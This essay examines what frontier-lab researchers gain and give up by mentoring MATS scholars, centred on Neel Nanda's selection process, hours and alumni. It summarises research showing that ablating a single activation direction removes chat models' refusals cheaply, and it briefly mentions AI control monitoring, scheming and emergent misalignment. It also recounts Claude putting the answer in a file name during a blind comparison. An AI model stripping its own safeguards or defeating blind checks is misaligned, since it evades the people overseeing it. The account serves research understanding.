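# What frontier lab researchers gain and give up by mentoring MATS scholars

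## How a lab researcher supervises a MATS stream, and how many hours it takes

MATS is a research fellowship in AI alignment, security and governance that pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors for a full-time project of about three months. MATS originally stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment and Theory Scholars, and the programme called its participants "scholars" before it switched to "fellows". It has run since late 2021, and by the start of 2026 it had supported more than 500 scholars with over 100 mentors (MATS, 2026).

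Some MATS mentors work at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, the frontier labs that train the most capable AI models. An hour they spend with a scholar is usually an hour away from their own safety research. MATS has described mentor time as its limiting constraint. Whether mentoring is a good use of a lab researcher's time depends partly on how many hours it takes. The best-documented case by far is Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

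MATS funds its scholars, so mentors don't have to raise money for stipends or compute. For the cohort that runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 in Berkeley and London, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month in technical streams and up to $8,000 in the others. (A stream is one mentor, or a group of mentors, with the scholars they select and supervise.) Over three months, a technical scholar can receive $19,200 in stipend and up to $48,000 in compute. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most scholars and mentors weekly, track progress and help with stalled projects. After the main programme, which MATS calls the research phase, scholars can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month. More than 80% of those who apply get one.

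Mentors choose their own scholars, but in most streams they join the selection process late. Applicants for the 2027 winter cohort first filled in a general form and took a short reasoning test. Those who advanced in the empirical track, which covers experimental work, then took one or two standard assessments of technical skill and research taste, meaning judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Mentors first read applications in the third stage, from October to early November. Many also hold interviews or set a work test then. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to match them.

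### Which lab researchers run streams

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internals of AI models to explain what the models do. He has worked with about 60 scholars. According to his MATS page, he spends "far too much time having MATS scholars" and is excited to take on more.

Several of his colleagues jointly supervise a Google DeepMind stream in London on scheming, the risk that an AI system pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. MATS's *Google DeepMind* page lists Victoria Krakovna as the mentor, and MATS places David Lindner in the same stream. The mentors write a list of projects, each with a primary mentor. Scholars rank the projects, and the mentors sort the scholars into teams of two or three. The teams get weekly guidance and otherwise run their own experiments. Mary Phuong, who works on controlling AI agents inside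 the company, has a separate London stream, according to MATS's *Mary Phuong* page.

Rohin Shah leads the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, which includes Nanda, Krakovna and Lindner, but the sources cited here do not identify him as a MATS mentor himself. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) named seven people on the team who had mentored MATS scholars: Arthur Conmy, Scott Emmons, Sebastian Farquhar, Krakovna, Lindner, Nanda and Alex Turner. They gave these names as examples, so the list may be incomplete, but Shah is not on it. MATS does not list him as a mentor in the Google DeepMind stream either. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that the team had advised over 70 pieces of outside work since the last summary, but they did not break that total down by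 person or programme.

Eleven Anthropic staff share one stream and one application. MATS's *Anthropic* page lists them as Ethan Perez, Sam Bowman, Samuel Marks, Nicholas Carlini, Kyle Fish, Joe Benton, Stephen McAleer, Trenton Bricken, Sara Price, Fabien Roger and Jack Lindsey. The programme opens with a session where researchers pitch projects, and scholars try projects out for about a week before stating their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, and other researchers can join as co-mentors. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* page describes an earlier version of the stream, shared with OpenAI, in which scholars met their project mentors weekly and the primary mentor made the main decisions.

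Conmy now works at Anthropic, which MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page listed as his employer by late November 2026. Some older descriptions place him at Google DeepMind, where he worked under Nanda after being a scholar himself. He still runs his own stream from London, and he interviews people from Nanda's trial period whom Nanda does not take.

OpenAI has the longest list of mentors, with 18 on MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* page in mid-2026, including Tomek Korbak, Micah Carroll and Jason Wolfe. MATS marked the list as tentative, so fewer may have supervised. Most scholars in the stream work closely with one or two mentors on a project that fits the mentor's current research.

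### Nanda's selection and meetings

Nanda screens his own applicants rather than waiting for MATS to do it. His round opens earlier than the others, and he selects almost entirely on samples of research. The process described below is the one he ran from August 2025.

An applicant spends about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they choose, then sends Nanda a write-up and a summary. Applicants may use AI tools and don't need a background in the field. Nanda looks for a clear hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and good decisions along the way. Ideally, he also learns something new from the write-up.

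He admits about 32 people to the exploration phase, which is paid, online and lasts five weeks. They work part-time for the first three weeks, reading, attending talks and trying small projects together, mostly under their own direction. For the last two weeks, they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Who continues after that depends largely on the quality of the sprint project.

About eight scholars continue to the 12-week research phase, which is in person. They work in pairs again, and each pair writes a paper. Nanda meets each pair for 90 minutes a week and answers some messages between meetings. He describes his main job as lending scholars his research taste while they develop their own. The scholars write the code and run the experiments day to day. Many then take a 3- to 12-month extension to finish the paper and sometimes write another.

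The first round of 2026 kept the same structure and sizes but changed the dates. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced about 32 places in a five-week exploration phase from 2 February to 6 March and about eight in a 12-week research phase from 1 June to 21 August. The 90-minute meeting length comes from the 2025 round, and the calculations below assume that Nanda has kept it.

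### Counting the hours

Nanda's eight scholars work in four pairs, and he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. That takes 6 hours a week, or 15% of a 40-hour week, and 72 hours over the 12 weeks. Each pair's project takes 18 of those hours, so another pair would add 18 more. Because two scholars share each meeting, each gets 90 minutes a week with Nanda but takes up only 45 minutes of his time.

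The extension can take more time than all of this. Six months is 26 weeks, so a pair that kept meeting weekly would need another 39 hours, for a project total of 57. Four such pairs would need 228 hours. They would also overlap with the next cohort, since scholars who finished the research phase in March 2026 and stayed for six months were still there when the summer scholars arrived in June. A mentor with four pairs from each cohort, all meeting at the full rate, would have 12 hours of meetings a week.

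The estimate of 39 hours for the extension is probably too high, because MATS expects scholars to work much more autonomously by then and mentors generally meet them less often. Meeting every second week would halve it to about 20 hours. The total should still include the extension, since about 75% of scholars go on to one and MATS estimates that extensions make up about 60% of all the time scholars spend in the programme.

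The 72 hours also exclude all the work before the research phase, including reading applications, each of which takes an applicant 12 hours or more, and judging around 16 sprint projects. As an illustration, if Nanda spent ten minutes on each of a hundred write-ups and half an hour on each sprint project, that would add about 25 hours. The total would then be close to 100 hours, not counting time spent answering messages or commenting on drafts.

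The exploration phase takes time in other ways too. In the winter of 2023-24, when it was still called the training phase, Nanda lectured, led sessions on open problems and did research live in front of the group. In the cohort before the August 2025 round, he helped eight to ten people who had not reached the research phase write papers from their sprint projects. That could be as many people as he formally supervises, and the sum of four pairs doesn't include them.

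Seventy-two hours is best read as a floor, then. It is the part of the work that sits in a calendar.

### How Nanda compares with other mentors

In the Winter 2023-24 cohort, about 20 mentors worked with 63 scholars, ten of them Nanda's. MATS surveyed the scholars at the end, and at least 56 answered. The median scholar reported that their mentor spent 2 hours a week communicating with them. The mean was 3 hours, so a minority must have had much more than the median.

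These are scholars' estimates rather than logged hours. The mentors included both lab staff and academics, such as a group at New York University, and the published result does not separate the two. It also counts only communication, so it too leaves out the hours a mentor spends alone with a draft.

The survey measured hours *per scholar*, so an hour-long meeting with three scholars would be counted three times. With roughly three scholars to a mentor, a mean of 3 hours implies about 9 hours a week for the average mentor if every conversation was one-to-one, and less if scholars shared meetings.

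For a scholar, Nanda's 90 minutes plus messages looks ordinary compared with the survey. Other mentors have more recently offered similar amounts of time. MATS tells scholars to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. Conmy holds a one-hour group meeting and adds others as needed, and MATS's *Victoria Krakovna* page lists one to two hours of individual meetings. These are offers, though, made before the work begins. In a later survey of alumni, MATS found that the mentors who gave less value generally had very limited time for their scholars or less mentoring experience.

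Nanda stands out for the number of scholars he takes. For the summer of 2026, MATS planned for 120 scholars and 100 mentors, or close to one scholar per mentor, down from about three in the winter of 2023-24. Many of those mentors share projects, so the number of scholars each one supervises varies a lot. But a lab researcher who supervises a single project at one or two hours a week will spend 12 to 24 hours in meetings over the research phase. That is at most a third of Nanda's 72 hours, so an estimate of the time MATS takes from lab staff will be too high for most of them if it is based on his hours.

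## The case that a few hours of mentoring go a long way

Nanda's case for mentoring is that research taste takes years to learn, but a researcher who has it can apply it to somebody else's project in minutes. Writing and debugging code fills most of the hours in a project, but beginners pick it up fairly quickly because they find out within minutes or hours whether their code works. Someone who chooses a problem may wait months to discover whether it was a good choice, and it takes years to see the results of enough choices to learn from them.

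In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda said that he can use these skills in a way that is "very cheap on my time". He has no time to write his scholars' code and often doesn't read it either, saying "I just hope it's not full of bugs." His idea of research taste includes choosing a topic, spotting which odd result deserves a follow-up, designing an experiment that separates two explanations, and knowing when to give up on a direction.

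Two scholars working 40-hour weeks put 960 hours into a 12-week project, and Nanda spends 18 hours meeting with them. After the Winter 2023-24 cohort, MATS asked mentors and scholars how large a grant they would have wanted in place of their research manager's help. From the answers of those who had saved time, MATS calculated that mentors valued an hour at about $690 and scholars at about $160. At those prices, 18 mentor hours cost as much as 78 scholar hours, or about one week's work by a pair. So a mentor would roughly break even by saving each pair one week in twelve. This ignores the time spent on selection and assumes that the pair's work is worth doing.

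Mentors seem able to save a scholar a week of work. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic supervised a stream together in early 2026 and discussed each project for just under an hour every Thursday. One of their scholars later wrote that these meetings sometimes showed that a full day's work could never have succeeded. The mentors also had scholars spend about five of the twelve weeks on small experiments before committing to a project. The scholar estimated that most other teams committed within two weeks.

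Scholars are also supposed to acquire some of their mentor's research taste. Nanda compares this to training a neural network. He says a researcher working alone gets few training signals, and gets them late, while a mentor can supply the right answer immediately. He advises scholars to predict what their mentor will say before asking, and to work out why when they guess wrong.

There is a little evidence on how much scholars learn. Scholars in the Winter 2023-24 cohort rated themselves at the start and end of the ten-week research phase. Their average score rose by 1.35 points out of 10 for research taste, 1.53 for technical skill and 1.93 for knowledge of the field. That fits the idea that taste is slower to learn, but the gap between taste and technical skill is small, and MATS had no comparison group outside the programme. The mentoring also varied a lot. One scholar said their research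 would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice on directions. Another had one weekly meeting of 20 to 30 minutes towards the end, spent it mostly on updates, and got almost no help between meetings.

The premise that coding takes most of the hours may also be going out of date. By early 2026, scholars were handing much of their coding to AI agents. Turner and Cloud's scholar found that Claude, Anthropic's model, built useful tools but was careless about experimental design. When asked to set up a blind comparison of two datasets, it would put the answer in the file name. As long as AI is better at code than at judgement, a mentor's judgement should matter more than before. If AI catches up on judgement too, scholars will need their mentors' judgement less.

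### Who decided what in the refusal paper

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, is one of the results Nanda cites most prominently from his stream. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. The team found that in a range of open models this behaviour depended on a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers that can be present more or less strongly. When the researchers removed the pattern, the models complied with requests they would normally have refused.

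They then built the change permanently into the models' weights, which cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. The edit did little other damage. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on a broad knowledge test after the edit, compared with 79.9 before. According to Nanda, the paper prompted projects at several frontier labs, including work at Meta on a fix.

The paper's statement of contributions lists who did what. Nina Panickssery first proposed looking for a refusal direction, and she supervised Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso in an earlier programme, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, where the project began. Arditi continued it at MATS with Aaquib Syed, under Nanda. Arditi led the research, discovered that ablating one direction was enough, and devised the edit to the weights. He and Obeso ran nearly all the experiments. Nanda was the "primary supervisor" and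 gave guidance and feedback throughout.

A supervisor could have influenced several decisions. The project started as an attempt to explain how one small model, Llama-2 7B, refuses requests, and it ended with a claim about many models. Somebody had to decide to pursue the broader claim. The team also had to decide how thoroughly to check the edited models for side effects and how strongly to word the conclusion. They called the work an existence proof and left others to work out the best way to find the direction.

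These are all matters of taste in Nanda's sense, but others supplied it too. According to the statement, Daniel Paleka suggested more thorough evaluations, and Wes Gurnee advised on methods and helped with the framing. The project shows that someone who runs none of the experiments can supervise an influential paper. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened without Nanda, since the scholars arrived with the central idea and had other good advisers.

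The paper's main finding has partly held up in later research. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

### Papers, practice and recruits

Mentoring can also get research done that the mentor has no time for. Nanda gave an example in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. He had worked out how a small neural network does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, but not how similar networks learn to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a set. When he raised the question at a party, two guests suggested that the answer lay in representation theory, a branch of mathematics. Bilal Chughtai, one of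 his early scholars, developed the idea into a paper.

By the time of the interview, other researchers had disputed the paper's account of the algorithm. Nanda had heard that the rebuttal was "fairly compelling" but hadn't read it, and he was leaving Chughtai to find out whether it was right. If the paper was wrong, closer supervision might not have prevented the error, but a mentor who leaves the details to scholars will sometimes put his name to results he hasn't checked closely.

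Other mentors report similar gains. In the Winter 2023-24 survey, one said a project to benchmark interpretability methods wouldn't be happening without MATS. Another credited an earlier MATS cohort with a line of work on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its activations. But many fewer mentors said MATS had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much from a ten-week programme. A lab researcher who takes scholars mainly to speed up their own projects may well be disappointed, at least the first time.

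Practice in managing people seems to be a more dependable benefit. Nanda said in 2023 that he was learning how to advise research, generate ideas and help others be more effective. He was trying to take on more of a leading role in DeepMind's interpretability team at the time, and he thought that close to a year of mentoring had put him in a "much, much better position" to do it. When he later became the team's lead, he had already practised for the job by mentoring. He told 80,000 Hours that he got the role more or less by accident, when the previous lead stepped down a few months after he joined.

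This benefit probably shrinks with experience. A first cohort can teach a researcher a lot about running projects that other people carry out, but Nanda has mentored about 60 scholars and presumably learns less from each new one. The value for him now has to come mostly from the research and the people.

Mentors at labs also see potential recruits at work. Three months of weekly meetings show how someone handles a failed experiment or a vague problem, which is hard to judge from a job interview. Arthur Conmy was one of Nanda's scholars in 2023. By 2025 he was leading Google DeepMind's applied interpretability team, which develops techniques for the company's products, and Nanda gave him "massive credit" for running it. Nanda also hired Josh Engels, another former scholar, and persuaded him to leave his PhD a few years early.

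Both men had written several strong interpretability papers before they worked with Nanda, so he didn't have to teach them how to do research. They say he still added a fair amount, but much of the benefit to DeepMind may have come from finding and attracting them.

Recruits can also help supervise scholars. Engels is a co-author with Nanda on a project by two scholars from the winter 2026 cohort, Daria Ivanova and Riya Tyagi. Conmy, now at Anthropic, has scholars of his own, and according to MATS he also helps them with research obstacles outside meetings. DeepMind lost a team lead when he left, but for AI safety as a whole, he is still doing the work and now training others to do it.

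### What other mentors say they gain

Nanda told The Inside View that mentoring is "such a good deal" and wondered why more researchers didn't do it. One possible reason, he said, is that he is unusually extroverted and can happily spend his evenings talking to nine scholars about their projects. The same hours would be a bigger sacrifice for someone who finds those conversations draining. A researcher with less developed taste, or less skill at explaining it, would also help scholars less.

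The broadest evidence on other mentors comes from the Winter 2023-24 survey, in which mentors rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10 on average. The benefits they reported most often were helping new researchers and gaining mentoring experience. On average, they estimated that MATS had made them 18% better at mentoring than a winter without it would have. One mentor valued the mentoring experience more than the research the scholars produced, and put the gain at three to six months' worth. That mentor planned to take two or three interns that summer, but might otherwise have felt confident taking only one or two.

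These answers have limits. It's hard to say what an 18% improvement in mentoring means, and people who agreed to mentor were likely to think well of it. The averages also include both academics who already supervise students and lab researchers who have never managed anyone, and the academics might get less from the practice.

In autumn 2023, Ethan Perez of Anthropic helped pilot research management at MATS. His research manager, a member of MATS's staff, sent him weekly written reports, which he said gave him almost all of the value of his one-to-one check-ins. Mentors normally seem to spend part of their time finding out how a project is going. Somebody else can do that, which leaves the meeting for decisions that need an experienced researcher. In the winter cohort that followed, however, the median mentor reported gaining only four productive hours over ten weeks from research management.

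Evan Hubinger, who later joined Anthropic, was the programme's original mentor. By Nanda's account, he spent his Fridays mentoring seven scholars. That comes to little more than an hour per scholar each week, so MATS has relied from the beginning on the idea that a small amount of a senior researcher's time is enough.

### What Nanda's alumni have done

In August 2025, Nanda reported that he had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years. He also counted more than 30 papers from his MATS stream and 15 papers at top conferences. Seven of his alumni were doing interpretability research at frontier labs, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He has now mentored about 60 people. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists one of them, Joseph Bloom, as Head of Model Transparency at the AI Security Institute.

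Thirty papers at 18 hours of meetings each would take 540 hours, or about 14 working weeks. If every pair had also kept meeting weekly through a six-month extension, the total would be about 43 working weeks. Either total is small for 30 papers, even after adding time for selection and comments on drafts. The papers' value is harder to judge. MATS says that since mid-2024 Nanda has grown more pessimistic about ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and has done less basic science. He would therefore probably not choose some of the earlier projects today.

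The bigger difficulty is that Nanda picks people who are likely to do well. His scholars have already passed the application project and the research sprint. He told 80,000 Hours that he tries to choose people who can already work fairly independently and have decent judgement. Many of them would surely have published papers and found good jobs anyway.

Five of the eight scholars in Nanda's summer 2025 cohort had little experience of interpretability. Halfway through the programme, some had already helped explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. So Nanda isn't simply choosing established interpretability researchers. But the sprint tests research ability directly, and a talented newcomer might have learned quickly under someone else.

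A fairer test would compare Nanda's scholars with people who narrowly missed a place, though this would be difficult because many of those people get help too. Of those who took part only in the exploration phase for the summer 2025 cohort, five found other MATS mentors through it, and others wrote papers with Nanda's help. If they did nearly as well as his scholars, the research phase might add little, or a much smaller amount of his time might already have helped them a lot.

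## The case that the hours are taken from work only lab staff can do

Mentoring can help scholars a great deal and still be a poor use of a lab researcher's time. Safety staff at a frontier lab can test a method on models that the company hasn't released. They know which changes are practical in a production system, and they can take a warning to the people who decide whether a model launches. A professor or a researcher at a non-profit can do little of this, but might supervise a scholar just as well. An hour of mentoring therefore takes a lab researcher away from work that is harder for others to do. On this argument, outside mentors should take on some of the scholars whom lab staff now supervise.

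In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and five colleagues wrote that their team picks problems according to its comparative advantage. Someone who planned their week on the same principle would give priority to work that nobody else could do. But that counts against mentoring only if the mentoring hours would otherwise go to such work and other people can supervise the scholars.

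### What outsiders can't easily do

Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he and his colleagues are "much better placed" than anyone outside to get a safety technique into Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. They know which evaluations the Gemini developers care about, including some that aren't public. They can also work directly with the models and write the code themselves instead of asking a busy engineer to do it.

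One of Nanda's examples is a monitor that shuts off a conversation when a user seems to be attempting a cybercrime. It has to catch these attempts without flagging ordinary traffic, and he says papers often don't check for such false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless requests would make 100,000 mistakes a day on a service that received 100 million such requests daily.

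Another obstacle is the company's own code. Anthropic once released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had turned up that concept inside it. Nanda imagined a "Golden Rule Gemini", with the concept of being ethical turned up instead. This would take almost no extra computation, but somebody would have to change heavily optimised code that many other teams use, and each team would need to know that the change didn't break their work. Teams would object less to a separate program that only reads the model's output. A researcher who works on a small open model never faces this problem, and so may not design around it.

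Rohin Shah, Nanda's manager, described similar constraints in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Google has to produce one set of model weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed, languages, instruction-following and safety. A change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another, so Google can make only a few safety improvements at a time, even though Shah's team knows of many.

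Shah said his team has plenty of ideas but finds it harder to implement them. Over the previous year or two, it had come to need people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. This strengthens the case against mentoring, because Nanda's scholars mostly write papers, and another good paper from outside won't help much if the lab is short of people who can get a known fix into Gemini.

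How much the lab loses therefore also depends on who is mentoring. It loses a lot of useful work when the mentor is an engineer who can get changes into the production system, and may lose less when the mentor is a researcher whose main strength is choosing problems.

The same is true of influence over decisions. Shah can't veto a launch, but if he thinks something is wrong, he takes it to Anca Dragan, who co-leads Gemini's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves. If she agrees, she can recommend to her superiors that the company not launch. Outsiders have no comparable route, but few insiders spend their time this way either. Nanda said that a few senior people deal with the rest of the company, while most of the others support them with research and engineering. So the worry about losing influence applies mainly to people like Shah, whom MATS doesn't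 list as a mentor, and much less to a junior member of his team.

If a safety researcher doesn't do this work, colleagues elsewhere in the company may not do it either. Nanda once assumed that if a change was worth making, someone at the company would already be making it, but he now thinks that is badly wrong. Some safety improvements that nobody opposes still take a very long time, or never happen, unless the safety team pushes for them. He also wants solutions ready before a problem blocks a launch, because rushed fixes tend to be shallower. An hour spent mentoring could therefore delay something useful.

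Neither man concludes that lab staff shouldn't mentor. Nanda was supervising scholars when he gave his interview, and several members of Shah's team mentor for MATS. Shah called company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in the technical work of making AI systems safe, but he said it to encourage people to join one.

### A lab mentor also knows what a lab can use

Labs do use outside research. When the interviewer asked which had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah's main example was work on AI control by Redwood Research, a non-profit. AI control means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it had hidden aims of its own. Shah's team had always planned to monitor its AI systems, and Redwood gave it a better way to judge whether the monitoring would work, including a distinction between models the developers trust and models they don't. Shah expects arguments of this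 kind to be the main case that Gemini is safe against loss of control in the medium term.

Redwood could develop the framework from outside, but it couldn't rebuild Google's permissions, so Google's staff still have to build the controls into the company's systems. Shah wants AI agents inside Google to have separate identities from the employees they work for, and to give a written reason for each permission they request.

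Shah's first advice to outsiders who want a company to use their research is to talk to somebody there before putting in much time. He said surprisingly many people don't. He also wants them to offer either a solution or a way to measure the problem, check how much computing and delay it would add, and try the simplest method properly before a fancier one.

A scholar with a lab mentor can have that conversation every week. The mentor presumably can't share private evaluations, but can warn early on that a monitor will be useless if it keeps interrupting ordinary users. So the knowledge that makes a lab researcher's own work valuable also makes their supervision more valuable, at least when the project is meant for a lab.

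This advantage is smaller for other projects. A professor could probably supervise a study of how a tiny network does arithmetic as well as someone at Google could. The case against mentoring is strongest for a lab researcher who supervises a project like that when they could be improving a production system.

Not everything a lab researcher does requires a lab. Nanda's interviewer recalled Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggesting that many researchers would find some lines of work easier outside the companies, where they have more freedom. If a lab researcher would otherwise have spent the evening on an experiment with a public model, an outsider could have run the same experiment. In that case, the lab researcher gives up no more by mentoring than the outsider would.

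It's also uncertain whether there are enough outside mentors to replace lab staff. If there aren't, good supervision is another kind of work that few people can do. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a shortage of senior people who can supervise others as a major bottleneck for technical AI safety organisations. If lab staff withdrew, some of their scholars would find another good mentor, but others might get a worse one or none.

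### What mentors said they gave up

MATS asked its Winter 2023-24 mentors what they would otherwise have done with the time they spent on scholars. Of these mentors, 95% said that taking one more scholar would have slowed their own projects, and a fifth said it would have taken time from the scholars they already had.

MATS also asked mentors how they would have spent the winter without the programme. For 74%, mentoring had taken time from projects they were already working on. The other 26% would have spent some of the time on projects they had no room for that winter. Some said they would have mentored for a different programme, so for them MATS may have displaced other mentoring more than research.

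These answers show that mentoring sets back mentors' own projects, but not by how much. A mentor who lost an hour a week and one who lost a day could both accurately say that their projects had suffered. The published results also don't separate lab staff from other mentors, so they can't show whether losing an hour does more harm when the mentor works at a lab.

The mentors didn't get all of that research time back through their scholars' work, since fewer than expected found that MATS had advanced their own agenda. Even so, many wanted more scholars. MATS was short of money that winter and gave most mentors fewer scholars than the maximum they had asked for. Since nearly all the mentors said another scholar would slow their own work, many must have thought the scholar was worth the delay. One mentor told MATS that its scholars were "definitely worth my time".

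MATS treats mentor time as its limiting constraint. It would rather turn away a strong applicant than accept a weak one, because a weak scholar uses up hours that a stronger one could have had. MATS defended this high bar by citing the 74% figure and describing the research that mentors would otherwise have done as highly valuable. Being this selective makes sense if the right scholar is worth more than the research the mentor gives up.

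That winter, though, money was also a constraint. Mentors' time was scarce, but some were willing to give more of it.

### Nanda's evenings

In 2023, Nanda told The Inside View that he didn't know how much longer his job would leave him time to take on scholars, though he hoped to fit in at least one more round. When the interviewer brought up his weekend research and his mentoring, he joked that he was much better at procrastinating than at doing his actual job. He described mentoring as something he did in his spare time, and he was spending about two hours a week on each project.

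He kept finding the time. By 2025 he said he could handle eight scholars "in like one evening a week". But he wasn't very good at getting people to move on, so he had about 16, which he called "kind of an issue".

The overrun is better evidence of a problem than the joke on Nanda's MATS page about spending "far too much time" on scholars, which doesn't show that he regrets it. The overrun shows how mentoring time can grow without a decision to increase it. Sixteen scholars on his usual schedule would need two full evenings a week instead of one. Many scholars stay on for an extension, and a mentor who likes them and their project has little reason to push them out. Meetings can run over too, and The Inside View's interviewer had heard that an hour-long call with Nanda at the end of the day could last two.

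Still, the opportunity-cost argument applies poorly to the evenings Nanda spends with scholars. If he would otherwise have spent them with friends, Gemini loses little. He enjoys the work, and he thinks he can have much more impact by making 10 to 20 other researchers better. His team has also received some of the benefit through the scholars he recruited.

However, a team lead could use some of those evening hours to read a colleague's draft or to rest before a difficult day. The reply also leaves out the work of selecting scholars, and Nanda hasn't said how much of it he does in working hours.

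Nanda's example carries over less well to researchers who don't share his temperament. He said that many supervise only "very grudgingly". Such researchers are unlikely to give up their evenings, so they will probably hold meetings during the working day. A lab researcher who mentored on Fridays, as Evan Hubinger did, would give up a fifth of the working week for about as many scholars as Nanda fits into an evening.

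Most lab mentors take on far less than that. If a researcher supervises one project for one or two hours a week and loses as much time again to tiredness afterwards, the total is two to four hours, or 5 to 10% of a 40-hour week. That loss matters for someone whose fix is waiting to go into a model, but one useful paper or one good hire could make up for it.

Enjoyment can also fade as requests become more frequent. Shah said that emails from outsiders asking about their research used to excite him, but now feel more like a burden because he gets so many. He thought most of the people who report to him would still be fairly excited about those conversations. A lab researcher mentoring a first scholar may feel that excitement too.

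Most public accounts of mentoring come from people who chose to do it. Nanda has explained at length why he takes scholars, but a colleague who turned MATS down to finish work for Gemini would have little reason to write about it. That colleague wouldn't appear in the Winter 2023-24 survey either. All the mentors who said another scholar would slow their research had already decided they had time for at least one.

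## Three questions that decide whether the hours are well spent

Nobody has measured how much lab researchers add by mentoring, compared with what they would otherwise have done. That depends on whether the scholars would have done as well anyway, whether someone else could take over part of the work, and whether the results come soon enough to matter.

### Would the scholars have done as well anyway?

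At the start of the Winter 2023-24 programme, MATS asked scholars what they would most likely have done that winter if it didn't exist. About 24% expected to do alignment research without a mentor, 21% to work at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% to take classes. Only eight people (13%) expected to do alignment research with a mentor. Seven of the eight were students, so some may have had a supervisor at their university.

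Most scholars, then, didn't expect to have a mentor without MATS. But MATS would continue if one lab researcher declined to mentor, and what happened to that researcher's scholars would depend on whether money or mentors were scarcer. In Winter 2023-24, when MATS was short of money, it gave places to the mentors for whom it thought an extra scholar would be most valuable. If a lab mentor had withdrawn, another mentor could have used the place, and the loss would have been the difference in the value of an extra scholar to each mentor. When mentors are scarcer than money, the place disappears and the scholar has only the alternatives in the survey.

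The number of scholars a mentor already has also matters. Nanda had ten that winter, and MATS thought that giving a new mentor one scholar might be worth more than giving an experienced mentor an eighth.

Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, says the programme aims more to speed up careers in AI safety than to convert people to the field. He thinks that without MATS, a junior researcher would realistically apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. Some would still succeed, but later. If mentoring gets someone into the same job a year sooner, the field gains only a year of their work.

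MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. An earlier figure, for alumni from before 2025, was 80%. The newer figure includes scholars who have had less time to find jobs, so the drop doesn't show that results have got worse.

A smaller follow-up, about five months after the extension that ended in July 2024, was less encouraging. MATS heard from 18 of the extension's 36 scholars. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 17% had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of any of them succeeding. Mentors had earlier judged that 41% of the scholars they assessed could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year. The sample is small, and some may have found lab jobs later, but the mentors were probably too optimistic.

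None of these figures isolates the effect of a lab mentor. The alumni percentage combines people supervised by lab staff with everyone else. MATS accepted only 15% of 429 applicants in Winter 2023-24, so its scholars were likely to do well anyway. They also got funding, an office and a group of talented peers. Thirty-eight percent of scholars chose mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the others chose their peers.

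A randomised trial could answer part of this. Kidd has discussed choosing at random among applicants for a cohort of more than 100 and comparing the results after 6 to 18 months. He said the risk would fall on "broader civilization" more than on the participants, presumably because MATS might turn away people who would have done important work. This trial would measure only the effect of MATS as a whole. To measure the effect of lab mentors, MATS would have to assign accepted scholars at random to mentors inside and outside labs, and ignore much of what makes a good match.

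### Do lab mentors steer scholars towards labs?

The value of a scholar's later career also depends on where they work. When MATS published its Winter 2023-24 results, a reader who worked in AI policy objected that scholars seemed too keen on the labs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the three organisations scholars most wanted at a career fair. The reader suspected that most scholars would do more good at a government AI safety institute, at METR or in a new organisation. The reader also argued that MATS influences what scholars want, because it chooses both the mentors and the scholars.

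MATS replied that the survey was mainly about whom to invite, and that most scholars were working on topics where labs had world-leading teams. Only 23 scholars had answered the survey. MATS had also approached 25 researchers about mentoring in AI governance for the next two programmes, and seven were interested. Only 3.7% of surveyed alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful.

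Nanda defended the labs too, while admitting that as a DeepMind employee he was "obviously pretty biased". He argued that some alignment research needs direct access to frontier models, and that whoever builds AGI should have a very good alignment team. He was sceptical of inexperienced researchers starting their own organisations, which he thinks is much easier with more experience.

MATS's ratings give the objection some support. Mentors scored how committed each scholar was to reducing risks from AI. Of the scholars who scored 5 out of 10 or lower, 63% had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. MATS thought lab mentors either judged more strictly or had more scholars with low commitment, and probably both. A lab mentor may therefore need to check whether an applicant wants to work on safety or mainly wants a job at a lab.

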